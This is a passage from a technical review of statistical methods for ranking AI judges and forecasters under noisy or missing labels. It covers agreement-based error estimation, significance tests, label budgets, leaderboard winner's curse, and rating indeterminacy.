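πh³ + (1 − π)f³ = 0.1543.

One solution is π = 0.3, h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, which gives e1 = 0.2 and e0 = 0.1. A second solution fits equally well, in which 70% of the items are really yes and the raters usually give the wrong answer. To choose between the two, the evaluator has to know whether yes or no is more often the correct answer, or assume that raters do better than chance. Liu and Chen also proved that agreement among four or more raters adds no further information about these unknowns.

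Hui and Walter (1980) found that two raters, or two medical tests, are enough to estimate error rates without gold labels if there are two groups of items with different true shares of yes. In each group, the two raters' answers can combine in four ways, which gives three independent frequencies. The six frequencies from both groups match the six unknowns, which are the true share of yes in each group and two error rates for each rater. A benchmark could use responses from a strong model as one group and responses from a weak model as the other. Each rater would need to have the same error rates on both groups, which is doubtful if the strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

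Liu and Chen tested their estimates on seven sets of yes/no questions with known answers, on topics from US state capitals to the prices of artworks. On the three sets about capitals, every estimated rate was within four points of the true one. On general knowledge and on skin lesions, the estimates were 14 to 16 points too low. For skin lesions, the estimates were 13% and 29%, compared with true rates of 29% and 43%. None of the estimates in the seven sets was too high, which is what one would expect if people shared misconceptions.

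Using the estimated rates, Liu and Chen then calculated a corrected Brier score for each participant without the answers, and compared it with the participant's true score. The two typically differed by between 0.04 and 0.09 on six of the sets and by 0.14 on skin lesions. These errors are several times the 0.0105 gap between the two example judges. Some of the error may be common to all participants and so not affect their ranking, but the method looks better suited to separating good forecasters from bad ones than to ranking forecasters with similar scores.

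### Scoring forecasters when the truth is out of reach

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that asked volunteers to forecast which of more than 6,000 claims from social and behavioural science would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Researchers planned only about 250 replications, and the results would take a year, so the organisers had to score the forecasts without them. They used everyone's forecasts to estimate a stand-in for each outcome, along with the stand-in's error rates. Each month they ranked participants by scores corrected for those error rates and gave prizes to the top scorers.

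The project's organisers compared these scores with true Brier scores on questions about art prices, where the answers were available, and Liu and Chen had found that the two matched well. For the scientific claims, the organisers could check the scores only indirectly. Survey forecasts weighted using the corrected scores correlated strongly with prices in a betting market on the same claims. The organisers caution that this doesn't prove they had found the best forecasters, because the surveys and the market drew on the same pool of participants, and a misconception common to that pool would also have produced agreement.

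Witkowski and colleagues (2017) proposed proxy scoring rules, which need no error rates. These rules compare each forecast with an estimate of the event's probability built from other people's forecasts. The ranking is right if that estimate is unbiased, which is Patton's condition again. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) explain in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* that Witkowski and colleagues recommended using the average forecast, moved away from 50% because averages tend to be too close to it.

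Wang and colleagues tested corrected scores and proxy scores on 14 sets of human forecasts, along with three methods that reward correlation between forecasters. They used each method to pick about a tenth of the forecasters, with a minimum of ten, and averaged their forecasts. On a Brier scale from 0 to 2, the averaged forecasts scored 0.225 with corrected scores and 0.230 with proxy scores, compared with 0.290 for the plain average of all forecasters.

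The scores were less reliable about individuals. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 60% of the people whom all five methods placed in the top 30% belonged there by their true Brier scores, compared with the 30% expected from random selection. The methods also failed on one of the art-price sets, where people wrongly said yes to two-thirds of the questions whose answer was no. On that set, the forecasters selected with corrected scores got 0.522 and those selected with proxy scores got 0.536, both worse than the plain average's 0.473.

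### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

All the agreement-based estimates assume conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't change the probability that another rater makes it too. Without the right answers, agreement is the only evidence of accuracy. If two raters misread an ambiguous question in the same way, the model treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy, just as it would if both had read the question correctly.

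Moderately correlated errors are enough to spoil a ranking. If two raters are each wrong 20% of the time, whatever the true answer, and err independently, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues measured among ten AI judges, both raters are wrong on 7.4% of items rather than 4%, and they agree on 74.7%. An evaluator who assumes independence would solve (1 − ε)² + ε² = 0.747 and conclude that each rater is wrong only 14.8% of the time.

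With the estimated error rate of 14.8% in the correction, the 0.95 judge gets a squared error of 0.107 and the 0.80 judge gets 0.099, which is still the wrong order. More items would only make the estimated rate more precise. If the raters always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everything and the estimated error rate would be zero.

Mistakes that the judge shares with the raters also bias the corrected score, even when the error rates are known exactly. In the earlier example with ε = 0.2, a judge that was right 80% of the time scored 74% because it and the labels were both wrong on 7% of items. The correction for accuracy subtracts ε and divides by 1 − 2ε, which gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 90% instead of 80%. Correcting for the shared mistakes would require an estimate of how often the judge and the labels are wrong together, which e0 and e1 don't provide.

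### Ranking models with judges of unequal quality

The independence assumption has carried over into recent work on AI judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that some judges count for more than others. In their model, judge k prefers model i to model j with probability

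1/(1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j))),

where s_i and s_j are the two models' quality scores and γ_k is the judge's discrimination. A judge with a high γ usually picks the response from the better model, even when the gap is small. A judge with γ near zero guesses.

The method estimates the quality scores and the γs together, from comparisons alone. The probabilities depend only on the product of γ and the quality gap, so doubling every γ and halving every gap would leave them unchanged. Xu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by fixing the average quality score and the average logarithm of γ at zero. They also need at least two models to differ in quality, because if every gap were zero, γ would not affect the probabilities and could not be estimated.

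In one panel of eight judges, γ ranged from 3.51 for kimi-k2-thinking-turbo to 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. If two models were half a point apart in quality, the first judge would prefer the better one 85% of the time and the second judge 51%.

In data that Xu and colleagues simulated from their own model, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true quality scores about 95% of the time. Intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike, contained the true scores less often, and did so even less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates.

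Ten AI judges compared 20 models on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. The judge-aware method's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 for the ordinary method. The judge-aware method also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues cite as evidence for the method. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with confidence intervals extending about 0.21 either side.

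Another test used a panel of six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Accounting for differences between judges raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference ranking came from fitting the same judge-aware model to the full data, so the result shows that the method can recover its own full-data ranking from a poor panel. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

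Xu and colleagues say that γ measures how strongly a judge follows the estimated ranking, not whether the judge is correct. Ranking judges by γ therefore ranks them by how well they conform to the panel. If most of a panel preferred long answers, the quality scores would partly measure length. The judges with the strongest preference for length could then get the highest γ values, and a judge that ignored length could look unreliable. The model assumes that judges err independently given the quality scores, and Xu and colleagues leave correlated errors and shared biases to future work.

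### Estimating the error rates from checked answers

Trusted experts can recheck a random sample of items to estimate the error rates directly, without assuming anything about how the raters' mistakes are related. The example with the 0.95 and 0.80 judges needed an estimate of ε within about 2.8 percentage points of the true 20%, and a 95% confidence interval that narrow requires about 800 rechecked items. The experts must not share the raters' blind spots, and the judge's errors must still be independent of the label errors.

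*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses half of each benchmark's labelled items to measure how often each judge in a panel is right, and the other half to test the panel's combined probability. A judge's weight depends on its accuracy, and a judge that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its votes count in reverse. In theory, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one right 70% of the time, provided the evaluator knows which is which.

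Li compared full panels of judges with panels of only the most accurate ones on JudgeBench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. On JudgeBench's 350 pairs, the full panel of 38 judges was right 73.9% of the time with a log loss of 1.224, while the best three judges were right 80.3% of the time with a log loss of 0.501. Dawid and Skene's method, applied to the full panel, was right 70.9% of the time but had a log loss of 1.682. Its probabilities were much worse than assigning 50% to every pair, which would have given a log loss of 0.693.

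Shared mistakes are the likely reason. Li sorted the 38 judges into nine families, and judges in the same family tend to make the same errors. Both methods of combining votes treat the judges as independent, so they count a few repeated mistakes as many separate pieces of evidence and push the probability close to 0 or 1. The full panel scored badly even when the judges' accuracies came from labelled items, so knowing each judge's accuracy doesn't prevent this.

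Li then recalibrated the combined probabilities on labelled items, using a curve with three adjustable parameters. This reversed the order, and the full panel now beat the best five judges on all four benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the full panel's log loss fell to 0.016, against 0.019 for the best five. Dawid and Skene's method improved to 0.014. Keeping only one judge from each family gave 0.0185, slightly worse than keeping all 38. Li concludes that evaluators with labelled data should keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel.

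The recalibrated losses look too good, however. An answer on the wrong side of 50% adds at least 0.693 to the total, so with an average loss of 0.016, at most 2.3% of pairs can be wrong. Before recalibration, the same panel was wrong on 26% of pairs, and the curve adjusts only the panel's combined probability, without adding information about the pair. One possible cause is that nearly all the correct answers were coded the same way, for example with the chosen response always listed as "yes". The curve could then predict "yes" almost every time, largely regardless of the judges' outputs. Repeating the comparison with the order of the responses randomised in both the labels and the prompts would show whether this was the cause. Until then, the results before recalibration are safer to rely on, and on JudgeBench and RewardBench they favour dropping the weak judges.

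## How much more data noisy labels demand

The theorems on robust losses concern expected scores, which a finite test set only approximates. The better judge can have the lower expected loss and still do worse on a particular benchmark of 500 items. Label noise makes this more likely, so an evaluator with noisy labels needs more data to be as sure of a ranking as one with clean labels.

### Testing whether a lead is real

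Economists usually compare two forecasts with a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. It averages the difference between the forecasts' losses across all occasions and divides that average by its standard error. If the forecasts are equally good and the sample is large, the result falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, so a result outside that range counts as evidence of a real difference.

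The same test works for AI judges. Suppose two judges are compared on 1,000 items. Only the first matches the label on 80 items, only the second matches it on 50, and both match or both miss on the remaining 870. The average difference is 0.03 and its standard error is about 0.0114, a ratio of 2.6. With 250 items and the same proportions, the ratio would be 1.3, and the evaluator could not tell the judges apart.

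Li and Patton (2017), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Accuracy using High Frequency Data*, point out that a test on a proxy is a test of whether two forecasts are equally close to the proxy, and they may not be equally close to the truth. With a robust loss and an unbiased proxy, the expected gap between the forecasts' losses is the same whether they are scored against the proxy or the truth, which allowed Hoga and Dimitriadis to show that the usual test remains valid. Noise in the proxy still makes a real difference between the forecasts harder to detect.

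### Why a more precise measure gives a stronger test

Hoga and Dimitriadis calculated how much harder. If the loss differences are uncorrelated over time, their variance under a robust loss is

the variance when scoring against the ideal forecast + the average of [φ′(x₁) − φ′(x₂)]² × the variance of the proxy.

The first term is the same for every unbiased proxy. For squared error, the bracket squared is 4(x₁ − x₂)², so noise adds the most to the second term on items where the two forecasts are far apart. A noisier proxy raises the second term without changing the expected gap, so the ratio in the test shrinks.

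In simulations, Hoga and Dimitriadis added measurement error to the target at six levels, from none to five times the target's variance. They used samples of 50, 100 and 500 observations and repeated each test 10,000 times. With squared error, the test wrongly rejected equal accuracy about 5% of the time at every noise level, as it should. At the highest noise levels, however, it rejected barely more often when one forecast was better. Their formula implies that a simple test of the average gap would need about 5.5 times as many observations at the highest noise level as with no measurement error.

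Holzmann and Klar give an example in which a better proxy makes the difference between forecasts significant. They simulated daily returns from a GARCH model and compared 1,000 GARCH forecasts with forecasts from three simpler models. With squared error as the loss and squared daily returns as the proxy, the test ratios were between 0.8 and 1.0, so the correct model's lead was far from significant. With realised variance from five-minute returns as the proxy, the ratios for the same forecasts were between 3.5 and 4.0. Switching the loss to QLIKE raised them to between 4.4 and 5.6.

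The benefit was less uniform on 1,261 days of Bitcoin returns, where a more precise proxy made little difference under squared error but helped considerably under QLIKE. The choice between two robust losses can therefore affect the strength of the test as well as which mistakes count most.

### A test on economic growth

Hoga and Dimitriadis also applied the theory to forecasts of US economic growth between 1985 and 2019. Statisticians estimate growth from spending or from income, and revise their estimates as tax returns and other data arrive. A third measure combines the spending and income estimates, and its developers argue that it is more precise than either.

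The forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls private economists, and from the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare. Each source included forecasts of the same quarter made one, two and four quarters ahead. A later forecast draws on more information, so it should be better, and a good measure of growth should make that easy to see. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two forecasts were equally good.

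| Measure of growth | Survey, 1 vs 2 quarters | Survey, 1 vs 4 | Survey, 2 vs 4 | Greenbook, 1 vs 2 | Greenbook, 1 vs 4 | Greenbook, 2 vs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, first release | 0.127 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.075 | 0.194 |
| Spending, latest release | 0.118 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.070 | 0.087 |
| Income, latest release | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.168 | 0.178 | 0.427 |
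| Combined | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.152 | 0.160 | 0.189 |

The later forecast had the lower average loss in every comparison. Revised spending figures gave a lower p-value than the first release in all six columns, and in six further tests that allowed the gap to vary with past results. The combined measure did best on the survey forecasts, but the latest spending figures did better than it every time on the Greenbook forecasts.

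The lowest p-value in any of the tests was 0.063, above the usual 5% threshold. Decades of quarterly data were not enough to firmly establish that a forecast made one quarter ahead is better than one made a year ahead. A real gap between two AI judges can likewise fail the test.

### How much bias a test can tolerate

Some proxies are biased even when they are precise. The correlation between two stocks, estimated from intraday returns, is a ratio of estimates and is unlikely to be exactly right on average. Li and Patton showed that the usual tests still work if the bias is small enough relative to sampling error. If P is the number of forecasts, their condition is that

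√P × (expected gap on the proxy − expected gap on the truth)

approaches zero as P grows. The loss need not be robust, and their introductory example uses absolute error. Sampling prices more often can satisfy the condition, but Hoga and Dimitriadis note that the number of intraday returns then has to grow faster than the number of days. Economists can't do this with growth figures, because they can't measure the economy every five minutes.

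For a benchmark, the nearest equivalent is to collect more ratings per item as the test set grows. This helps only with biases that shrink as ratings accumulate, which excludes a preference for long answers shared by the whole rater pool.

Li and Patton's condition also implies that a given bias does more harm in a large benchmark than in a small one. Suppose exactly one of two judges matches the label on 13% of items, and faulty labels shift the expected gap between the judges by half a percentage point. On 150 items, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points, so the shift hardly matters. On 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.36 points, and the shift could decide which of two close judges ranks first.

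Random error is the bigger worry in small samples. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (Wang, An and Zhu, 2021) criticises Patton's approach for considering only long-run expectations, since a noisy proxy can easily rank the worse forecast first in the short run. Suppose the true variance is 1 and two forecasters predict 1 and 0.5. The forecast of 0.5 has the smaller squared error on any day when the squared return is below 0.75, which is 61% of days if returns are normal. The correct forecast has the lower average error in the long run because its advantage on the other days is larger, but a test would need about 250 days to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

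Wang and his co-authors therefore limit the influence of extreme returns on the proxy. This introduces some bias, so they relax the limit as the sample grows. They compared two forecasting methods on 691 days of Bitcoin data, and the same method had the lower squared error under both the ordinary and the limited proxy. Over 180-day windows, the other method came out ahead for longer periods under the ordinary proxy than under the limited one. This is evidence that the limited proxy gives more stable rankings, but they may not be more accurate, since Bitcoin's true volatility is unknown. Yes/no labels have no extreme values to limit, so evaluators of AI judges have to reduce the noise in other ways.

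### How many more items flipped labels require

Uniform label flips at rate ε multiply the accuracy gap between two judges by 1 − 2ε but hardly change the noise in the measured gap. The noise stays about the same because, whether or not the labels are right, exactly one judge matches the label on each item where their verdicts differ, and the two judges score the same on every other item.

If the judges give different verdicts on a proportion D of items and the measured gap is g, the variance of the difference on one item is D − g². The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level is about

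7.85 × (D − g²)/g².

Since g² is usually much smaller than D, noisy labels multiply the number of items needed by about 1/(1 − 2ε)². This factor is 1.2 at ε = 0.05, 1.6 at 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4.

Suppose two judges differ by 3 points in true accuracy and give different verdicts on 15% of items. With perfect labels, the evaluator needs about 1,300 items to detect the difference. With 20% of labels flipped, the gap in measured accuracy shrinks to 1.8 points, and the evaluator needs about 3,630 items.

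Correcting the labels for the known flip rate doesn't reduce the number of items needed. It restores the gap to 3 points but also multiplies the standard error by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2ε), so the ratio of the gap to its standard error is unchanged.

Judges that report probabilities can need a larger increase. The earlier pair report 0.95 and 0.80 and are right 95% and 97% of the time. If they err independently, the variance of the difference in their squared errors is 0.049 with perfect labels. With corrected labels at ε = 0.2, Hoga and Dimitriadis's formula adds 0.114 for label noise, which raises the number of items needed from about 3,500 to 11,600, or 3.3 times as many. The factor is higher than 2.8 because the judges report different confidence, so a flipped label adds noise even when they agree on the verdict.

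The size of the gap between two judges matters even more than the flip rate. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed, a larger increase than flipping a fifth of the labels causes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same inverse-square rule to votes between two AI models, where detecting a 60–40 preference takes about 200 votes and detecting a 52–48 preference takes about 4,900.

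### More items or more labels per item

An evaluator can reduce ε by collecting several labels per item and taking the majority, or spend the same money labelling new items. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that one label per item is best for comparing the accuracy of two yes/no classifiers once the budget is large enough. They conjectured that this also holds for small budgets, and found no exception in a numerical search of more than four billion cases.

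Labeling three times as many items once improves a test more than labeling each item three times. If each label is right with probability q, taking the majority of three multiplies the measured gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Spreading the same number of labels over three times as many items divides the standard error by √3, or about 1.73.

The table continues the example of two judges 3 points apart. Each rater is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others.

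| Labels per item | Error rate of the majority | Items needed | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3,630 | 3,630 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 2,080 | 6,230 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 1,670 | 8,330 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 1,490 | 10,460 |

With five noisy labels per item, a comparison needs about 1.3 times as many items as it would with one perfect label per item, and 6.4 times as many labels in total. One noisy label per item gives the same statistical power with fewer than half as many labels in total, but requires more items.

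A similar rule applies when the target is the share of users who prefer an answer and the evaluator averages the votes on each item. With k votes in total and m on each item, the variance of the average gap is (m × item variance + vote variance)/k, where item variance is how much the gap would vary across items if the true shares were known. For a given k, the variance of the average gap is lowest with one vote per item (m = 1).

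These calculations leave out the cost of new items. If only 2,000 suitable items exist, as might happen with clinical cases or expert-written problems, one label per item doesn't give enough power in the example, but five do. Items may also be expensive, because someone has to write the prompt, generate the responses and run every judge on them. In the example, three labels per item become cheaper than one when preparing an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, and five become cheaper than three at about 5 times.

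Dorner and Hardt's result extends to label errors that are correlated with the judges' errors, but they note that it can fail if the label errors favour the worse judge. This happened in the earlier example, where raters mislabelled 40% of the hard items and the worse judge ranked first. Adding more items with one label each would only make that wrong ranking more certain. Majority votes can reverse it, but even with independent raters, the better judge ranks first only once each hard item has 17 votes.

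When each item gets only one label, the labels also have to come from enough different people. One strict rater who labels 500 items makes the same kind of mistake throughout, so those labels contain less information than one label each from 500 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' behaviour across items increased the budget needed for a significant result. With mean absolute error as the metric, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the DICES data and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity data set.

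Those numbers are far higher than one label per item. Absolute error may explain part of the difference, since averaging many votes reduces the distortion it causes. The numbers are still a reason against applying Dorner and Hardt's advice to graded ratings, or to a benchmark that a handful of people labelled.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

When a ranking includes many judges, the top judge's score tends to overstate its true performance, even if each judge's score is unbiased. This happens because the top judge was probably lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

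In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this effect on 14 public language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the excess to the benchmark's full size. They used samples smaller than the benchmark (about 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500) because ordinary resampling can fail when models are nearly tied.

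By this estimate, luck inflated the top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and by more than one point on seven of the benchmarks. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, several top models had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks, so the data could not clearly separate them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted top score | Models in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
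| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs, two systems tied for first place. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues attribute to luck.

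To check the method, researchers split each benchmark in half at random, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Without an adjustment, the winner's score on the first half was too high by an average of 2.38 points. The adjustment reduced the average error to 0.73 points. These figures overstate the problem on full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large. By the same rule, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

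The benchmarks in the study rank language models, but the argument also applies to leaderboards of AI judges, where noisy labels make the problem worse. Suppose 20 judges are equally accurate, any two of them give different verdicts on 15% of items, and the benchmark has 500 items. On average, the winner's score will be about 2.3 points too high. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves this figure unchanged but shrinks real differences in accuracy to 60% of their size, so a 2.3-point lead due to chance looks like a real difference of 3.8 points.

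Xu and colleagues take the published responses and verdicts as given, so their adjustment covers only luck in the choice of tasks. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use AI judges to score responses, and the adjustment doesn't account for how much the scores could change if those judges were rerun. Resampling also can't reveal shared errors, so a judge that repeats the labels' mistakes could come first in almost every resample.

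## Experiments with several ratings per item: which judge gets chosen

Collecting several ratings per item averages out random mistakes, but it can't recover information that the rating form doesn't capture. Most forms make raters pick one answer, even when they would accept two. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters when choosing an AI judge. The final version of the study compared nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by a method that allows several answers. Most of the detailed results come from an August 2025 version with eight judges, where the figure is 30%.

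### What a forced choice leaves out

In the model of Guerdan and colleagues, each rater has a set of answers they find reasonable. For a yes/no question about toxicity, the set can be toxic only, not toxic only, or both. Raters sometimes slip and act on a different set from the one they hold. The form allows only one answer, so they choose one from the set they act on. The distribution of these forced choices is FEθ*, where θ* gives the share of raters holding each set, E the probabilities of slips, and F the probabilities of choosing each answer from each set.

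In an invented example, 25% of raters think a comment can only be called toxic, 45% think it can only be called not toxic, and 30% think either answer is reasonable. If raters must choose one answer and the last group splits evenly, 40% will choose "toxic" and 60% "not toxic". If raters are instead asked to tick every reasonable answer, 55% will tick "toxic" and 75% "not toxic".

The sets can't be recovered from the forced choices, because a 40–60 split would also fit a population in which no rater accepts both answers. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the sets are recoverable only if the form has a separate option for each one, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when both answers are reasonable. Without that option, collecting more forced choices per item does not resolve the ambiguity.

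The missing information matters to a moderator who wants to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. That rule would remove the invented comment, even though most raters chose "not toxic" when forced to pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should set this cutoff, which they call τ, instead of leaving it to how each rater habitually chooses when two answers seem reasonable.

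### Three measures, three rankings

Running an AI judge repeatedly on the same item also gives a distribution of answers. The table scores three invented judges on the comment above. Judge A finds the same answers reasonable as the humans do, in the same proportions, but always chooses "toxic" when it finds both reasonable. Judges B and C never find both reasonable.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
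| Forced choices of "toxic" (humans: 40%) | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Sets containing "toxic" (humans: 55%) | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Sets containing "not toxic" (humans: 75%) | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| Matches the human majority vote | no | yes | yes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from human forced choices | 0.045 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Squared error on answer sets | 0 | 0.045 | 0.225 |
| Removes the comment at τ = 0.5, as humans would | yes | no | no |

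Taking the majority vote discards how closely the humans were divided, so B and C tie even though C is far from a 40–60 split. The divergence separates B from C but still ranks A behind B, because A and the humans choose differently when both answers are reasonable. Only the squared error on answer sets ranks A first, and A is the only judge that makes the right decision about the comment.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that two measures rank judges the same way on every possible test only if each is a monotone transformation of the other, meaning that for any given human ratings they always put two judges in the same order on a single item. Otherwise, there is some item on which the measures order two judges differently, and they will also rank those judges differently on a test made up entirely of that item. The comment in the table is such an item for each pair of the three measures.

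Two error measures that agree on every single item can still rank judges differently over a whole test. Absolute and squared error always rise together on one item, but a judge that misses by 0.10 on one item and 0.50 on another has a lower mean absolute error than a judge that misses by 0.35 on both (0.30 versus 0.35) and a higher mean squared error (0.130 versus 0.1225). The theorem also doesn't show how often such reversals happen on real benchmarks.

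### Which divergence corresponds to log loss

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the human distribution first, it is the sum over answers of h log(h/j), where h is the human share and j is the judge's share. Log loss measures this divergence, so if the target is the split of forced choices, one randomly drawn vote per item is enough to give the right expected ranking.

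With the judge first, the sum is j log(j/h). The judge's probabilities now multiply the log of the human share, so noise in that share no longer cancels when we compare two judges. The divergence is also infinite whenever a judge gives nonzero probability to an answer that none of the sampled raters chose. Several of the tasks in the study have only three ratings per item, and if 80% of people favour one answer, three raters will be unanimous 52% of the time.

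The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which keeps it finite. It isn't a robust loss either. With one vote per item and a true split of 60–40, a judge gets the best expected score by reporting about 66%, not 60%. More votes per item shrink this error.

The reported results conflict on which of these to use. The main text of the August version says the human-first divergence did best among measures based on forced choices, but the caption to a fuller set of results in the appendix says the judge-first version was reliable and the human-first version poor. The guide to the study's software, which Luke Guerdan posted on GitHub (as lguerdan), recommends Jensen–Shannon, while the theory favours putting the humans first.

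None of the three measures can make up for the missing answer sets. Forced choices are a biased proxy for the share of raters who would accept "toxic", averaging 40% in the example where the target is 55%. Ticks on a tick-all-that-apply form are an unbiased proxy for that share. By Patton's argument, squared error against even a single rater's ticks per item should rank judges correctly in the long run, as long as the raters are a random sample and make no mistakes.

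### Slips by the raters

To study slips, Guerdan and colleagues simulated judges by randomly changing the human answer sets, then added errors to the human ratings. Squared error on answer sets was about as reliable with the errors as without them. Forced choice was more harmful and led to severe misrankings when humans and judges differed in how they chose between two reasonable answers.

The software guide explains the first result by noting that slips affect only the human ratings, not the judges. That isn't a sufficient reason, since a bias towards long answers also affects only the human ratings, and it can reverse a ranking. Slips shift the human shares and so change the gap between two judges, as any biased proxy does. The order survives if these changes are too small, on average, to outweigh the true gap. In the simulation they mostly cancelled because the judges' differences were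 random, which Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge. (Their formal condition looks only at the direction of the shift, which is stricter than necessary, and the sign in its statement is the reverse of the one in its proof.)

Even purely careless rating errors favour judges that hedge, as flipped labels do. If 90% of raters mean to tick "toxic" and every rater has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box, 82% will tick "toxic". A judge that predicts 80% then has a squared error of 0.0004, while a judge that correctly predicts 90% has one of 0.0064. Randomly perturbed judges are unlikely to differ systematically in how much they hedge, but a cautious model and a confident one might.

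The model also assumes that every rater has the same probabilities of slips and forced choices. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, instead assume that some raters are more severe than others and that some keep to the middle of the scale. They use a multi-faceted Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each output and the severity of each rater together. A benchmark with three ratings per item may need this kind of correction, because one severe rater can account for a third of the evidence on an item.

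### Eleven tasks with reconstructed answer sets

The 11 real tasks include judging whether a comment is toxic, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a summary is fluent. The sentence tasks have 100 human ratings per item, and the summary tasks have eight. Guerdan and colleagues ran every judge ten times per item with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a prompt to select all reasonable answers.

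The human raters had given only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to derive the raters' answer sets from an assumed value of β, the probability that a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the invented comment, 60 of every 100 raters chose "not toxic" and 15 of those 60 would also have accepted "toxic", so β is 0.25. The researchers could estimate β for the judges, and it varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 on the fluency of summaries. They then tried values from the judges' range for the humans.

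For each value of β, the experiments tested the top judge under each measure on two tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property is. Choosing by squared error on answer sets gave better judges than choosing by any other measure, at every value of β. Measures based on the majority vote did badly even when β was small. The human-first divergence stayed close to squared error until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

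On summary fluency, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on the judge-first divergence. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the estimate's error. The mismatch occurred even with β set to zero for the humans, because the judges' answers changed between the two prompts. On one of the sentence tasks, by contrast, the judge ranked first by Cohen's kappa also gave the best estimate.

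The design favors squared error on answer sets, because the two jobs are themselves defined by answer sets. It also can't show that real answer sets contain information that forced choices lack. Within a task β is the same for every item, so if a share v of raters chose "toxic", the reconstructed share who would accept it is always v + β(1 − v). At β = 0.3, that share reaches 50% when v reaches 29%, so raising β from 0 to 0.3 has the same effect on the humans' filtering decisions as lowering the cutoff on ordinary votes from 50% to 29%. Real answer sets would add information if β varied from item to item, which seems likely, since some comments are much more ambiguous than others. The experiment does show that an evaluator can pick the wrong judge by testing it at one cutoff and using it at another, or by testing it with one kind of prompt and using it with another.

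The same assumption makes a proposed repair look easy. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample of about 100 pairs and using them to convert the remaining forced choices. In their tests, this worked almost as well as knowing the exact conversion, but they had to estimate only one constant. With real ratings, it might be necessary to estimate a different β for clear and ambiguous items.

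### A case study of toxic comments

An earlier draft of the study tested five judges on comments from the Civil Comments data set. Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human majority most often. It was also the best judge for filtering if β was zero for the human raters. Mistral Small was best if β was 0.3 or more. At β = 0.3, choosing Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced agreement with the humans' filtering decisions by 34.5%.

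In the August version, with eight judges, Mistral Small was again the best filter but came seventh on forced choices. The example in the software guide has a different winner, o3-mini, which was not one of those eight and came fourth on forced choices. The winner clearly depends on which judges are compared, but in each version the wrong judge came first on forced choices.

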